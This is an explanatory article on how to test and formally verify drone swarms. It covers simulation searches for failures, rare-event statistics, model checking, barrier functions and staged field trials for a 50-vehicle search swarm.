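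Testers also can't sample an opponent's behaviour the way they sample wind. The Department of Defense notes that there is no realistic data on how adversaries will act in future conflicts, and that adversaries conceal their plans and try to mislead observers. Old data may not help much, because an opponent who has watched the swarm operate has a reason to do something new. Testers can ask a separate team to play the opponent and search for weaknesses, but if that team finds none, the swarm may have few weaknesses or the team may have missed them.

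### Can designers predict emergent behaviour?

Control theorists, who study how to make systems behave as intended, choose the vehicles' rules so that the group has a particular property, then work out the conditions under which it keeps that property. They tend to be more optimistic than some people, who conclude that emergent behaviour is inherently unpredictable and that no amount of testing can make a swarm trustworthy.

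Whether a swarm is predictable depends on what the tester needs to know. In the Vicsek model, anyone who knows the model can predict that the particles will agree on a direction when noise is low and density is high. But nobody can predict which direction from the density and noise alone, because it depends on the random starting positions and errors.

Control theory can also cover cases that nobody has tested. If the vehicles in a swarm steer by averaging their headings with their neighbours', and all start between −20 and 40 degrees, their headings will stay in that range as long as there is no noise. This is true for any number of vehicles in any arrangement, however often their neighbours change, so it covers all 1.1 quadrillion patterns of lost contact. If noise adds an error of at most one degree at each step, the headings after 30 steps must still lie between −50 and 70 degrees.

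I find this more convincing than the claim that emergence is unpredictable by nature, at least for properties that designers can express in an equation. It is less convincing for properties that depend on how a machine-learning system perceives the terrain or on what an opponent does, because designers may not have an accurate equation for either.

A guarantee can also be true without covering what the operator cares about. If the swarm splits into two halves that can't sense each other, one half could fly at −20 degrees and the other at 40. Every heading is still within the guaranteed range, but at 10 metres per second the halves move 600 metres further apart every minute. Designers would need a separate proof that the swarm stays together, and where they can't find one, testers would have to search simulations for the conditions that split it.

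## Searching simulations for harmful group behaviour

Automated searches of simulated missions can find failures that nobody anticipated, but only if the testers' definition of failure covers them. The Department of Defense includes searches for outliers and boundaries among its methods for testing autonomous systems.

### From a definition of harm to a repair

For the 50-vehicle search swarm, a search for accidental splits could go as follows:

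1. Testers define the harm, for example that five or more vehicles spend over 30 seconds at least 1 km from the rest without an order to do so.
2. They choose group measures that show how close each run came to that outcome, such as the widest gap between groups.
3. They decide which conditions to vary and how far, such as wind of up to 15 metres per second and radio losses of up to 50%.
4. Software searches those conditions for runs in which the swarm splits.
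5. Testers replay each failure with the same random numbers to confirm it, then with new ones to see how often it happens.
6. They look for the cause by removing one thing at a time. If the swarm still splits without the radio losses but not without the wind, the wind matters.
7. Developers repair the fault.
8. Testers rerun the failure, some missions that used to succeed, and the whole search, because a repair can create new faults.

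The definition in step 1 can leave out a serious harm. In *RSFuzz*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a search-and-rescue algorithm whose drones all take off from one point. In the first 200 experiments, every failure was a collision between drones. The algorithm could not avoid these collisions, and its designer hadn't counted them as failures. Zhou and colleagues then stopped counting them too. This let the researchers find other problems, but their results for that algorithm leave out its most common accident.

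A definition of harm can also be too broad. Jung, Ahad and colleagues point out in *SWARMFLAWFINDER* that an earlier testing method treated every split in a swarm as a failure, although one of the algorithms they tested splits and re-forms its groups on purpose to search faster. A better definition of harm for such a swarm would be ground left unsearched or vehicles out of contact.

### What group measures can miss

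| Measure | How testers calculate it | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Length of the average of the vehicles' directions, from 0 to 1 | Two halves flying east 2 km apart score 1 |
| Spread | Average squared distance from the swarm's centre | Two vehicles about to collide hardly change it |
| Connectivity | Number of separate groups after joining every pair of vehicles in radio range | A swarm that depends on one vehicle to link its halves still counts as one group |
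| Separation distance | Shortest distance between any two vehicles | Vehicles that have strayed far from the swarm seem very safe |
| Task completion | Share of the area searched by the deadline | A swarm can search 90% of the area without entering the valley where the crew is |

Alignment scores can also make an orderly swarm look disorderly. Fifty vehicles circling a point score about 0, the same as 50 moving at random. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors* (Mattson and Brown, 2023) describes a set of five measures from earlier research. One of them, rotation around the group's centre, would distinguish these two cases.

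The minimum separation recorded in a simulation depends on how often the software records positions. If two vehicles close at 20 metres per second and the software records their positions twice a second, they move 10 metres relative to each other between records. They could collide even though the smallest recorded distance was 5 metres.

A poor measure can also cause a failure if the swarm itself relies on it. Jung and colleagues found that an algorithm called Adaptive Swarm measured its progress by the average position of its drones. The average hid stragglers until the swarm could no longer advance. The repair made the leader wait for the stragglers.

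Jung's dissertation, *Toward Robust Swarm Algorithms via Precise Causal Analysis*, argues that common measures such as swarm size and coherence capture little of how a swarm reacts to its surroundings. Jung instead proposes measuring the "degree of causal contribution". Software repeats part of a run without one obstacle or neighbour and records how much each drone's movement changes. If removing an obstacle changes a drone's movement by 2 metres and removing a neighbour changes it by 0.1 metres, the obstacle had more influence. The measure helps testers find causes and can direct a search towards runs in which the drones influence one another in new ways. But it requires a lot of computation. Zhou and colleagues calculate that one 700-second mission with 15 drones would need 1,400 × 19 = 26,600 extra runs.

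### Planned and random sampling

In planned sampling, testers choose all the conditions beforehand and spread them evenly. Jablonski, Mezzacappa and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation Experimentation of Swarms*, did this for the US Army with a simulated search for 919 earthquake survivors in Kobe. They varied the number of drones from 10 to 50, the radio range from 50 to 800 metres, and the proportions of drones assigned to relay messages, search close together or search far apart. They chose 1,000 settings and ran each ten times, because some survivors' positions changed at random. They also measured how densely the drones' radio network was connected and how quickly messages spread.

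Jablonski and colleagues then trained a neural network on 750 of the settings to predict how long a search would take. For 100 settings outside the training set, its predictions were generally within the range of the simulated results. In one of these, however, the last part of the search took much longer than predicted. A tester should investigate such an outlier, even though a designer studying how radio range affects search time can ignore it.

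Planned sampling is good at finding trends and poor at finding rare failures. Suppose one condition in 100,000 makes the swarm fail. If testers try 10,000 conditions at random, their chance of including a bad one is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.095$$

or about 9.5%. They will probably see 10,000 successes. Repeating the same settings makes this worse. Jablonski and colleagues' design also had 10,000 runs, but 1,000 random settings would have only about a 1% chance of including a bad one.

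The 3/n rule means testers need 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure this rare at least once. The hundred fast computers in the earlier example could simulate them in 20 hours, so random sampling is practical at this rate. But if the simulator only runs at real speed or the failure is 100 times rarer, the search takes 83 days.

*Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) describes a simplified simulator for a single drone that runs about ten times faster than the detailed version. Testers use it to find dangerous conditions, then check those in the detailed simulator. They may still miss failures that the simplified version can't produce. Failures found in an easier-to-test substitute also often don't happen in the real system, according to *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026). Its method corrects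 the substitute's results with a limited number of tests on the target system, and found up to twice as many failures as random sampling in tasks such as driving.

### What guided search gains

A guided search uses near misses to choose which conditions to simulate next, while random sampling does not. For example, if the minimum distance between vehicles falls from 20 metres to 12 as the wind strengthens, a guided search tries stronger wind next. This works well if the swarm approaches failure gradually, but less well if the failure is abrupt, as it might be near the noise threshold in the Vicsek model, because runs just short of the threshold may appear normal.

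Zhou and colleagues' tool, RSFuzz, scores each moment of a mission on five rules covering distance from obstacles, speed, acceleration, distance from neighbours, and progress towards the goal, then searches for disturbances that lower the total score. In these tests, the disturbance was an outside drone that flew near the swarm without touching it. Four drones running Adaptive Swarm failed in 278 of 2,000 missions when the disturbances were random, and in 1,803 when RSFuzz guided them.

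Without any disturbance, the same swarm failed in only one of 50 missions (2%). Across all three algorithms and several swarm sizes, the failure rate was 2–6% without disturbances and 52–99.9% with guided ones. The high rates measure how often the software could find a disturbance that caused a failure, not how often such a disturbance would occur. In the more successful of RSFuzz's two versions, the outside drone could also jump instantly to a new position, which no aircraft can do. The low rates aren't reliable estimates either, since one failure in 50 missions is consistent with a true rate of up to about 9%.

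### Estimating the rate of a rare failure

To get a failure rate from a search that favours dangerous conditions, testers have to correct for how often those conditions occur. Suppose strong wind and heavy radio losses coincide on one mission in 1,000, and the swarm splits on 1% of those missions but never otherwise. Its overall failure rate is then one in 100,000. Ten thousand random runs would include about ten missions with both problems, and probably no splits. If testers instead simulate both problems in all 10,000 runs, they should see about 100 splits. They can then calculate

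$$\frac{100}{10{,}000}\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}=\frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

Statisticians call this approach importance sampling. It gives testers 100 failures to study and an estimate of the true rate from the same number of runs. But if strong wind and heavy radio losses actually coincide on one mission in 100, the true rate is ten times the estimate. The calculation also leaves out any splits that happen in calm weather, so testers should keep some runs for conditions that seem safe. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) describes adaptive versions that concentrate runs in high-risk conditions. One version divides the conditions into groups and avoids leaving any group without runs.

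Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure instead of estimating the overall failure rate. According to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a learning program chooses disturbances such as weather and sensor noise, and earns a higher reward for causing a failure with likely disturbances. A collision in moderate wind would score higher than one in a hurricane. Researchers have used the method to find the most likely ways that aircraft with a prototype collision-avoidance system could collide in mid-air. Knowing the most likely failure helps developers decide what to repair first, but many unlikely failures can together pose a greater risk.

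### What the swarm-testing tools have found

An early tool, Swarmbug, started with a known failure and searched for a setting that would prevent it. Jung, Ahad and colleagues (2021) describe four drones running Adaptive Swarm that meet a moving obstacle. The obstacle pushes one follower towards another and then approaches the second follower, which is programmed to avoid the obstacle, avoid two neighbours and keep its place in the formation. These instructions nearly cancel out, so the drone barely moves and the obstacle hits it.

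Swarmbug doubled the distance at which drones react to objects, from 0.3 to 0.6, and the swarm completed all 4,199 test missions. For comparison, the researchers set the distance to 0.4 by hand. The swarm passed 200 simulated missions, but then two real drones collided. By the 3/n rule, 200 successes only suggest a failure rate below about 1.5%, and disturbed air also affected the real drones. At 0.6, the real drones finished safely.

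A repair can prevent crashes but cause other problems. Another of Swarmbug's candidate repairs succeeded in 96% of more than 4,000 missions but often made drones stop or fly backwards when an obstacle was still far away. Swarmbug therefore ranks repairs by how little they change the swarm's original behaviour.

SwarmFlawFinder, from the same researchers, searches for failures nobody has seen yet, and RSFuzz is its main successor.

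| Tool | Algorithms tested | What it found | Simulation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmbug | Four | Seven valid repairs | About 20 hours for each repair in the Adaptive Swarm example |
| SwarmFlawFinder | Four, with 4 to 15 drones | 42 flaws | 24 hours per algorithm |
| RSFuzz, more successful version | Three, with 4 to 15 drones | 41 distinct failures | 57 hours in total |

In addition to the search time, connecting SwarmFlawFinder to each new algorithm took a graduate student 8 to 15 hours. Zhou and colleagues report that SwarmFlawFinder took 144 hours in their tests and found 27 distinct failures in three algorithms. But they were comparing it with their own tool, and they had to rebuild part of SwarmFlawFinder from its published description. *SwarmBox* (2026) offers a shared testbed because results from separate, custom-built ones are hard to reproduce or compare.

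The flaws fall into a few classes:

- Rules conflict in a crowd. As Adaptive Swarm grew from four drones to eight, collisions between its drones rose from 10% to 68% of the failures that RSFuzz found.
- A drone avoids one object without checking whether another is in its new path.
- The swarm keeps waiting for a crashed drone to finish its task.
- One drone has a false position and the others react to it. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) shows that this can cause collisions elsewhere in the swarm.

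Repairs for different flaws can also conflict. When Jung and colleagues applied all their repairs to Adaptive Swarm at once, failed missions fell from 1,554 to 104. The swarm could still get stuck near an obstacle, because one repair made the drones wait for stragglers and another made them avoid obstacles more strongly. After the researchers weakened some of the repairs, SwarmFlawFinder found no failures in 24 hours.

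All of this is research software. Jung and colleagues found 46 algorithms but could test only four, because 20 would not run and 22 either lacked real cooperation or couldn't include outside objects. The number of flaws in those four is a poor guide to how many a military swarm would have.

Newer tools cover more of the system. *System level test case generation and execution* adapts a single-drone search method to swarms by adding their shared task. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) tests mode changes, emergency behaviours, control handovers and interactions between drones, which a search limited to flocking can easily miss.

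AI can also suggest which faults to test for. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) describes an AI-driven search of PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used autopilots for single drones. The search proposed 428 possible flaws, and the researchers confirmed 105 distinct ones through simulation and manual checks. One flaw could let a drone keep flying towards its next waypoint after being told to pause, and others could let commands send a drone outside its permitted area. Every vehicle with the same autopilot would share these faults, but a search that modelled only the swarm's flocking rules would miss them.

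### Looking for new behaviours

Novelty search looks for behaviour unlike anything in earlier runs, whether or not it is harmful. The software describes each run with a few numbers, such as the group's speed, spread and rotation, and compares them with the most similar runs so far:

$$\text{Novelty}(b)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{distance}(b,A_i)$$

Here b is the new run and A₁ to Aₖ are the k earlier runs closest to it. The software keeps the settings that score highest, combines and alters them, and runs new simulations with the resulting settings. A behaviour becomes less novel each time it appears, so the search has to keep finding different ones.

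Mattson and Brown tried this on 24 simulated robots controlled by only four numbers, two wheel speeds for when a robot sees another and two for when it doesn't. On average, the search found all six known group behaviours. When they gave each robot a second sensor, they found two more behaviours, a winding loop and a ring inside another ring. The winding loop appeared once in 160 random samples, and their search never found it.

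Mattson, Clark and Brown (2023), in *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots*, mixed two kinds of robot in one swarm and found 23 behaviours, 18 of them new. Random sampling sometimes did better than novelty search, partly because the software sorted 5,000 runs into 20 clusters and showed a person one example of each, so a rare behaviour could be missed. Showing a person the most novel runs during the search uncovered 91.4% more behaviours than the fully automated method. If a swarm splits in only one of 5,000 runs, a tester might therefore not see it, even though it is in the data.

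The choice of measures also affects which behaviours a search finds. In *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) compared five hand-made measures with ones that a neural network learned from videos of simulated swarms. Three searches with the hand-made measures missed dispersal, in which robots spread out to cover an area, because it looked too much like random movement, but the learned measures found it. The team also tried 30 discovered behaviours on eight real robots and reproduced 27 within three attempts. Their original, less realistic simulator had produced two behaviours that the real robots couldn't perform, so a surprising result may come from a fault in the simulator.

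These robots are much simpler than the search swarm's vehicles, since a drone can have hundreds of adjustable settings. Novelty search also returns many harmless or meaningless runs, which someone has to judge. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) combines novelty with the severity, variety and frequency of failures. A swarm tester could do the same and reserve some runs for novelty alone.

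### When a search finds nothing

After 10,000 random runs without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the simulated failure rate is below about 0.03%. That limit is still 30 times the rate in the one-in-100,000 example. A guided search that finds no failures doesn't put a limit on the failure rate, because the software didn't choose its conditions at random. It shows only that this search, with its particular measures and limits, didn't find a failure in the time available.

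The results for Adaptive Swarm show how much a search can miss. SwarmFlawFinder found 20 distinct failures and RSFuzz found 25, and 17 seem to be common to both. RSFuzz found eight crashes that SwarmFlawFinder, the older tool, had missed, but it found none of SwarmFlawFinder's three stalls. RSFuzz's score gave a lot of weight to obstacles, so the drones crashed before they could run out of time. Zhou and colleagues suggest giving progress more weight when testers want to look for stalls.

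The overlap between two searches can give a rough idea of what both have missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. If the two tools searched independently and every failure was equally easy to find, the total would be about

$$\frac{20\times 25}{17}\approx 29$$

The tools found 28 failures between them, which would leave only one undiscovered. But both tools disturbed the swarm with outside drones, so they probably missed some of the same failures, and the true total could be much higher. Comparing two very different methods, such as random sampling and novelty search, would be more informative.

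Testers can also check a search by planting faults. Suppose developers add a different known fault to each of 20 copies of the software, without telling the people who run the search. If the search finds 19 of them but nothing in the real software, that is fairly good evidence that the real software has few faults of the same kinds. If it finds only eight, the team should improve the search before relying on it. Some of the planted faults should come from other swarms' failures, because developers who use only their own ideas will probably choose faults that their search already looks for.

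## Proving properties of a swarm mathematically

A simulation search examines a sample of what a swarm might do. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a system has, or lacks, a stated property. The proof covers everything the model can do, including cases nobody thought to simulate. But it applies only to the model, so testers also have to find out how closely the real swarm matches it.

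### Checking every state

The most common method is model checking. An engineer writes a vehicle's rules as a model made of states and transitions between them, and expresses the property to be proved in a logic with terms such as "always" and "eventually". A program called a model checker starts from every permitted starting state and follows every transition until it finds no new states. If any path breaks the property, the program outputs that path. Otherwise, the property holds for the model.

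In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues applied this method to the alpha algorithm, which keeps robots together using only short-range radio. Each robot drives forward and repeatedly checks how many others are in range. If there are too few, it turns round and drives back. Once it has found the group again, it turns in a random direction so that the robots don't all converge on one spot.

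In the model, each robot occupies a square on a small grid, faces one of four directions and is in one of two modes, "forward" or "coherence" (trying to rejoin the group). The property to be proved is that whenever a robot loses contact, it eventually regains it.

With two robots moving at the same time, the property held on every grid from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8, but it failed with three. In one failing path, two robots drive north, one behind the other, while the third drives south. The third loses contact after one step, turns round and follows the others at the same speed for ever. The first two are still in range of each other, so neither reacts. Dixon and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in an ordinary simulation. Roboticists already knew of this weakness, but the model checker found it without being given any hint where to look.

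The property is also weaker than it sounds. Dixon and colleagues point out that four or more robots could split permanently into two groups and still satisfy it, because every robot would have a neighbour. It also sets no deadline for reconnecting, so a vehicle that took three hours to reconnect would satisfy it, even if the search lasted only 40 minutes.

The result also depends on whether the robots move simultaneously or take turns. When they took turns, the property failed even for two robots, because one had to wait before it could react to losing the other. Dixon and colleagues think simultaneous movement is the better model, since the real robots check their connections several times per movement step and so react at almost the same time. If radio losses delayed those checks by several steps, the proof for two robots would no longer apply.

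### How quickly the states multiply

On a 7 × 7 grid, each robot in this model has 7 × 7 × 4 × 2 = 392 states. Two robots have 153,664 joint states and three have about 60 million. Ten vehicles with 400 states each have up to

$$400^{10} \approx 10^{26}$$

joint states. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than three billion years. Engineers call this state explosion.

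Some of those states may be unreachable, and many tools process states in large sets instead of one at a time. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) put the capacity of such tools at around 10¹⁵ states and beyond, which is enough for about six of these vehicles. Tools have improved since then, but handling a million times as many states would allow for only two more vehicles.

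NASA faced a much larger version of the problem with ANTS, a concept for sending 1,000 spacecraft of about a kilogram each to explore the asteroid belt. Planners expected to lose 60% to 70% of them, and controllers on Earth would be too far away to correct mistakes quickly. In *Experiences applying Formal Approaches in the Development of Swarm-Based Space Exploration Systems*, Rouff, Hinchey and colleagues described part of the mission in four formal languages to compare the languages.

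One of these languages gives each action a relative frequency. Rouff and colleagues used it to calculate that a "leader" spacecraft would settle into spending a third of its time communicating, a third reasoning and a third processing data. But this result follows from frequencies the researchers chose themselves, and it describes a single spacecraft. They found no effective tools for working out the emergent behaviour of more than two spacecraft in that language. Dixon and colleagues note that the ANTS team did not carry out full verification experiments, so the ANTS study can help with choosing a language but doesn't show that a swarm of 1,000 would be safe.

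### Leaving out detail

Engineers can shrink a model by leaving out details, a technique called abstraction. If a model records only which of five tasks each vehicle is doing, ten vehicles have about 9.8 million joint states instead of 10²⁶. However, engineers can't use a model without positions to answer questions about collisions.

A safe abstraction keeps every behaviour of the full system and may add others. A property proved for the abstraction therefore also holds for the full system, but a failure in the abstraction may be one that the full system can't produce. Dixon's grid isn't a safe abstraction because its edges wrap around. A lost robot that leaves on the west side reappears in the east and may meet the group again, which no real aircraft could do. Dixon and colleagues checked that the wrapping made no difference to the failing paths, and they proved that such a failure also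 occurs on every larger grid.

If the vehicles are identical, the model can simply count how many are in each state. Fifty vehicles with five possible tasks have about 9 × 10³⁴ joint states if the model tracks each vehicle, but only

$$\binom{54}{4} = 316{,}251$$

if it counts them. The saving comes from forgetting which vehicle is which, so the model can't tell whether the same five vehicles have been missing all along.

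In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, Konur, Dixon and Fisher combined counting with probabilities to study a swarm of 100 to 500 robots that search for food, grab it, carry it to a nest and rest. Searching uses energy and food provides it. Using the probabilistic model checker PRISM, they found a 0.59 probability that the swarm would keep at least its initial energy from a certain time onwards.

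The figure of 0.59 seems to describe a mixture of rich and poor places, because the calculation covered every chance of finding food from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. In the simulations, a swarm gained energy when the chance was above 0.5 and lost energy when it was below, so an operator who knew that the chance was 0.3 should expect the swarm to lose energy.

The counting also removes most of the randomness. If 20 robots are searching and each has a 10% chance of finding food, the model moves exactly two of them on to the next task. In reality, there is a 12% chance that none of them finds anything (0.9²⁰). Konur and colleagues also left out the time robots spend avoiding one another. Their method can show how a large swarm behaves on average, but a tester worried about rare failures needs a model that includes both randomness and avoidance time.

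### Proofs for any number of vehicles

A proof for 50 vehicles may not apply to 51, or to the 43 still flying after some batteries run out. Parameterised verification is an attempt to prove a property for every group size. The general problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can always finish with the right answer.

*Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues, 2013) describes how safety can be undecidable even for a simple system. Identical machines pass a "token" one way round a ring, and the token carries a single value, either 0 or 1. No program can determine, for every such system, whether rings of all sizes are safe. The usual explanation is that a large enough group of simple machines can act as a computer's memory, so a program that could answer every such question could also tell whether any computer program ever stops, which is impossible.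 A proof for one particular swarm may still be possible, and under stricter conditions checking a small group is enough to answer the question for all sizes.

Suppose the search vehicles share one landing pad, and a vehicle may land only while it holds a token that carries no information. The designers want to prove that no two vehicles ever have permission to land at the same time.

In a ring of 50 vehicles, the other 48 affect any two vehicles, A and B, only by holding the token for a while. If the property doesn't depend on the exact number of steps, a delay caused by 23 vehicles between A and B is equivalent to a delay caused by one. It matters only whether A and B are adjacent or have other vehicles between them, and a ring of four includes both arrangements. Checking rings of up to four vehicles therefore shows whether the property holds for every size. At 400 states each, four vehicles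 have about 26 billion joint states, while 50 have about 10¹³⁰.

The number four is called a cutoff. Aminof and colleagues show that for a property about k vehicles at a time, the cutoff is 2k in a ring, and k + 1 if any vehicle can pass the token to any other. The argument requires identical vehicles that always pass the token on eventually and can't choose which direction to send it in or accept it from. If they can choose both, the problem becomes undecidable even for properties about one vehicle in a two-way ring. The property also can't mention "the next step", which Kouvaros and Lomuscio explain would make it possible to count the vehicles.

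A real swarm could easily break these conditions. A vehicle might crash while holding the token, after which no other vehicle could land. If the swarm splits and each half creates a replacement token, two vehicles could land at the same time.

Synchrony can also determine whether a general method exists. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues, 2017) studies robots that move between positions on a ring of any size. Safety is decidable if the robots all act together, but undecidable in general otherwise. The paper also reports that handmade proofs of such algorithms have often contained errors, which is a good reason to let software check them.

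### When a behaviour appears only in large groups

Some behaviours need a minimum number of vehicles, so a swarm can't reasonably be expected to show them at every size. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio look for an emergence threshold, a group size at and above which a property always holds.

The procedure tracks a few robots exactly and, for the rest, records only which states at least one robot occupies. It then calculates how many robots a swarm needs to produce every relevant behaviour of this simplified model. Adding robots beyond that number can't change whether the property holds, so a single check at that size gives the answer for all larger swarms.

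Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this to a simplified version of the beta algorithm, which was designed to fix alpha's problem with stragglers. They checked whether every robot would know that it would eventually be permanently connected to all the others. On a 5 × 5 grid, the calculated size was 16, and the property failed there. It therefore fails for every swarm of 16 or more on that grid, which no number of simulations could establish.

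The result doesn't cover swarms of fewer than 16 robots, and a larger grid would need a new calculation. The phrase "any number of robots" is also odd for a grid of 25 squares, because a thousand robots would have to share them. The model therefore ignores crowding and collisions, which would probably worry a tester most.

These proofs also assume that the robots are identical, which is no longer true when one develops a fault. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes research that adds faulty robots to a model of the alpha algorithm and finds the proportion of faulty robots at which the algorithm's properties fail. It also reports that a partly failed robot caused more trouble than a completely failed one. For example, a robot with dead motors and a working radio could keep the others near it. Testers should therefore ask for proofs that include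 partial faults.

### Learned controllers

Model checking is easiest when engineers have written a vehicle's rules as a short list. A controller trained by machine learning has a neural network with many numerical settings instead of such a list. In a common type of network, each unit is on when its input is positive, and passes that input along, or off, and outputs zero. Fifty such units can have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of on and off, and the checker may have to consider many of them at every step.

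*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) presents a method for verifying several neural agents that remember what they have seen and act in an uncertain environment. Earlier methods typically handled only one agent, ignored uncertainty, left out memory or covered a limited period, and most did at least two of these. The new method can check behaviour over unlimited time, such as whether an agent always stays in a safe region or reaches its target and remains there.

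This is progress, but such a proof covers only one trained network, so someone has to repeat it if the developer retrains the network. The proof also needs a model of the network's inputs. Such a model is fairly simple to build for the distance to a neighbour, but much harder for a camera image of a forest in fog.

### Barriers for boundaries and separation

Most proofs about robots barely account for momentum or wind. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025), a survey, found 117 papers that described the system with states and transitions and only 12 that used differential equations, the usual mathematics of motion. Control theorists work with these equations, and one of their main tools for safety is the barrier function.

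A barrier function h is positive when the vehicle is safe and zero at the limit. For a boundary, h can be the distance left before the vehicle reaches it. The controller must ensure that

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\alpha h$$

where α is a positive number that the designers choose. The vehicle may approach the boundary, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. It follows that

$$h(t) \geq h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$$

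which never reaches zero, so a vehicle that starts inside stays inside.

With α = 0.1 per second, a vehicle 100 metres from the boundary may approach it at up to 10 metres per second, and a vehicle 20 metres away may approach at up to 2 metres per second. Software on the vehicle checks each intended movement against this limit and, if the movement would exceed the limit, changes the movement as little as possible to comply.

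For separation, h can be the distance between two vehicles minus the required five metres, with each vehicle responsible for half the permitted closing speed. The proof covers one pair at a time, so it works for 50 vehicles as well as for two and avoids state explosion. Designers can also use barriers to keep the vehicles in a chain within radio range of one another, which would prevent the splits that caused problems in earlier examples. But if one vehicle in the chain gets stuck, the barriers keep the others near it.

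A vehicle that can hover can always obey these limits by stopping, so proving that it obeys them doesn't show that it will complete its mission. That needs a separate proof or tests. The barrier for a fixed-wing aircraft has to allow for the space the aircraft needs to turn.

The guarantee can fail in wind. Suppose a wind that the controller doesn't account for pushes the vehicle outwards at 3 metres per second, while the vehicle keeps heading for the boundary as fast as the rule allows. It settles 30 metres outside (3/0.1), where the rule makes it fly back at 3 metres per second, cancelling the wind. The example criteria allow a breach of that size only if it lasts less than 10 seconds, so this vehicle would fail.

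Position errors have a similar effect. If each of two vehicles may be 2 metres from its estimated position, they could be 1 metre apart when the calculated distance between them is 5 metres. The designers can require a calculated distance of 9 metres instead, but only if they know the largest likely error.

### What happens to the assumptions outdoors

*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) reports an outdoor test of a related guarantee on eight small drones. Each drone calculates and broadcasts a box meant to contain every position it could reach in the next four seconds, allowing for GPS error. If two boxes overlap, the drones take avoiding action. No drones collided in the test.

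Each check took about half a second on average, and broadcasting the box by radio accounted for 300 to 500 milliseconds of that. Fifty drones on the same radio network would probably wait longer to send their boxes.

The size of the boxes also depends on computing time. When Phillips and colleagues allowed one millisecond to calculate the boxes for two drones, the boxes were so large that they overlapped, but with 50 milliseconds they were small enough not to overlap. The prediction uses a simplified model based on the drone's current speed, so a sharp turn or gust could carry a drone out of its box.

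An assumption about sensing can be just as exact. In an example from Kouvaros and Lomuscio's 2013 paper, a robot moves along a numbered track and must stop somewhere from 2 to 4. Its sensor may be off by at most one, so it stops when the reading is 3 or more. The highest possible reading at position 1 is 2, and the lowest at position 4 is 3, so the robot always stops within the range. If the sensor could be off by two, the robot might stop at 1 or continue to 5.

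The table lists what the main guarantees assume about a real swarm.

| Guarantee | Sensing | Timing | Communication | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two alpha robots always reconnect | Each detects the other whenever it is in range | Both react in the same step | No message goes missing within range | Equal speeds and exact turns |
| The foraging swarm keeps its energy | Every robot has the same chance of finding food | Each task follows fixed time limits | Not modelled | Robots spend no time avoiding one another |
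| Only one vehicle may land at a time | A vehicle knows whether it holds the token | No vehicle keeps the token for ever | The token is never lost or copied | A vehicle clears the pad before passing the token on |
| Large beta swarms never settle into one permanent group | Robots know exactly which squares are occupied nearby | All robots move together | Perfect within one square | Robots can share squares on a small wrap-around grid |
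| Barriers keep vehicles apart and inside the boundary | Position errors stay within the margin | Updates arrive before the situation changes much | Neighbours' positions are available | Vehicles can slow down as fast as the rule demands |
| Boxes reveal possible collisions | GPS errors stay within the assumed range | Boxes arrive before they expire | Nearby drones receive each other's boxes | Drones stay inside their predicted boxes |

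Testers can measure whether each assumption behind a proof holds. If a separation proof allows position errors of up to 2 metres and delays of up to half a second, they should record both throughout a flight, including behind hills and with all 50 radios transmitting. A flight with errors of 3 metres might still end without a collision, but the proof would not guarantee it.

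## Moving from simulation to field trials

Testers can move from simulation to field trials by replacing simulated parts with real ones a few at a time. The Department of Defense recommends iterative testing of this kind, including "live, virtual, and constructive" tests that combine real equipment with simulated equipment and forces. Flying all 50 search aircraft at once would show how the real swarm behaves, but it is a bad way to start because a fault that a computer could have found quickly might destroy vehicles or injure someone.

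### Four steps from simulation to live groups

For the 50-vehicle search swarm, the sequence might look like this:

| Step | What it can reveal | What must agree before the next step | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation with simplified vehicles | Conflicting rules, splits and rare combinations of conditions | A second simulator, built differently, gives similar results | Failures appear that nobody can explain |
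| The real flight software with simulated vehicles | Crashes, late messages and wrong changes of mode | The group behaves as it did in the simplified model | The software can't keep up at normal speed |
| Five real vehicles with 45 virtual ones | Effects of wind, position errors, radio losses and battery life | The real vehicles' paths and response times fall within the predicted range | A vehicle leaves the area or ignores a stop command |
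| Live groups of 10, 20, 35 and 50 | Crowding, overloaded radios, and problems with launch and landing | Results at each size match a forecast made from the smaller sizes | Any near miss that nobody can explain |

Before the first flight, testers need to define what counts as agreement between the simulation and the field results. Suppose the simulation predicts that 95% of orders will take between 30 and 70 seconds to complete. If the prediction is right, about 19 of 20 real orders should fall within that range. The chance of four or more of the 20 falling outside it is less than 2%, so four misses would be a good reason to correct the simulation before adding vehicles. The predicted range also has to be narrow. A range of five seconds to five minutes would agree with almost every flight but wouldn't show whether the swarm could meet its 90-second limit.

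An unexpectedly good result is also a reason to pause, since it means that the simulation has left something out.

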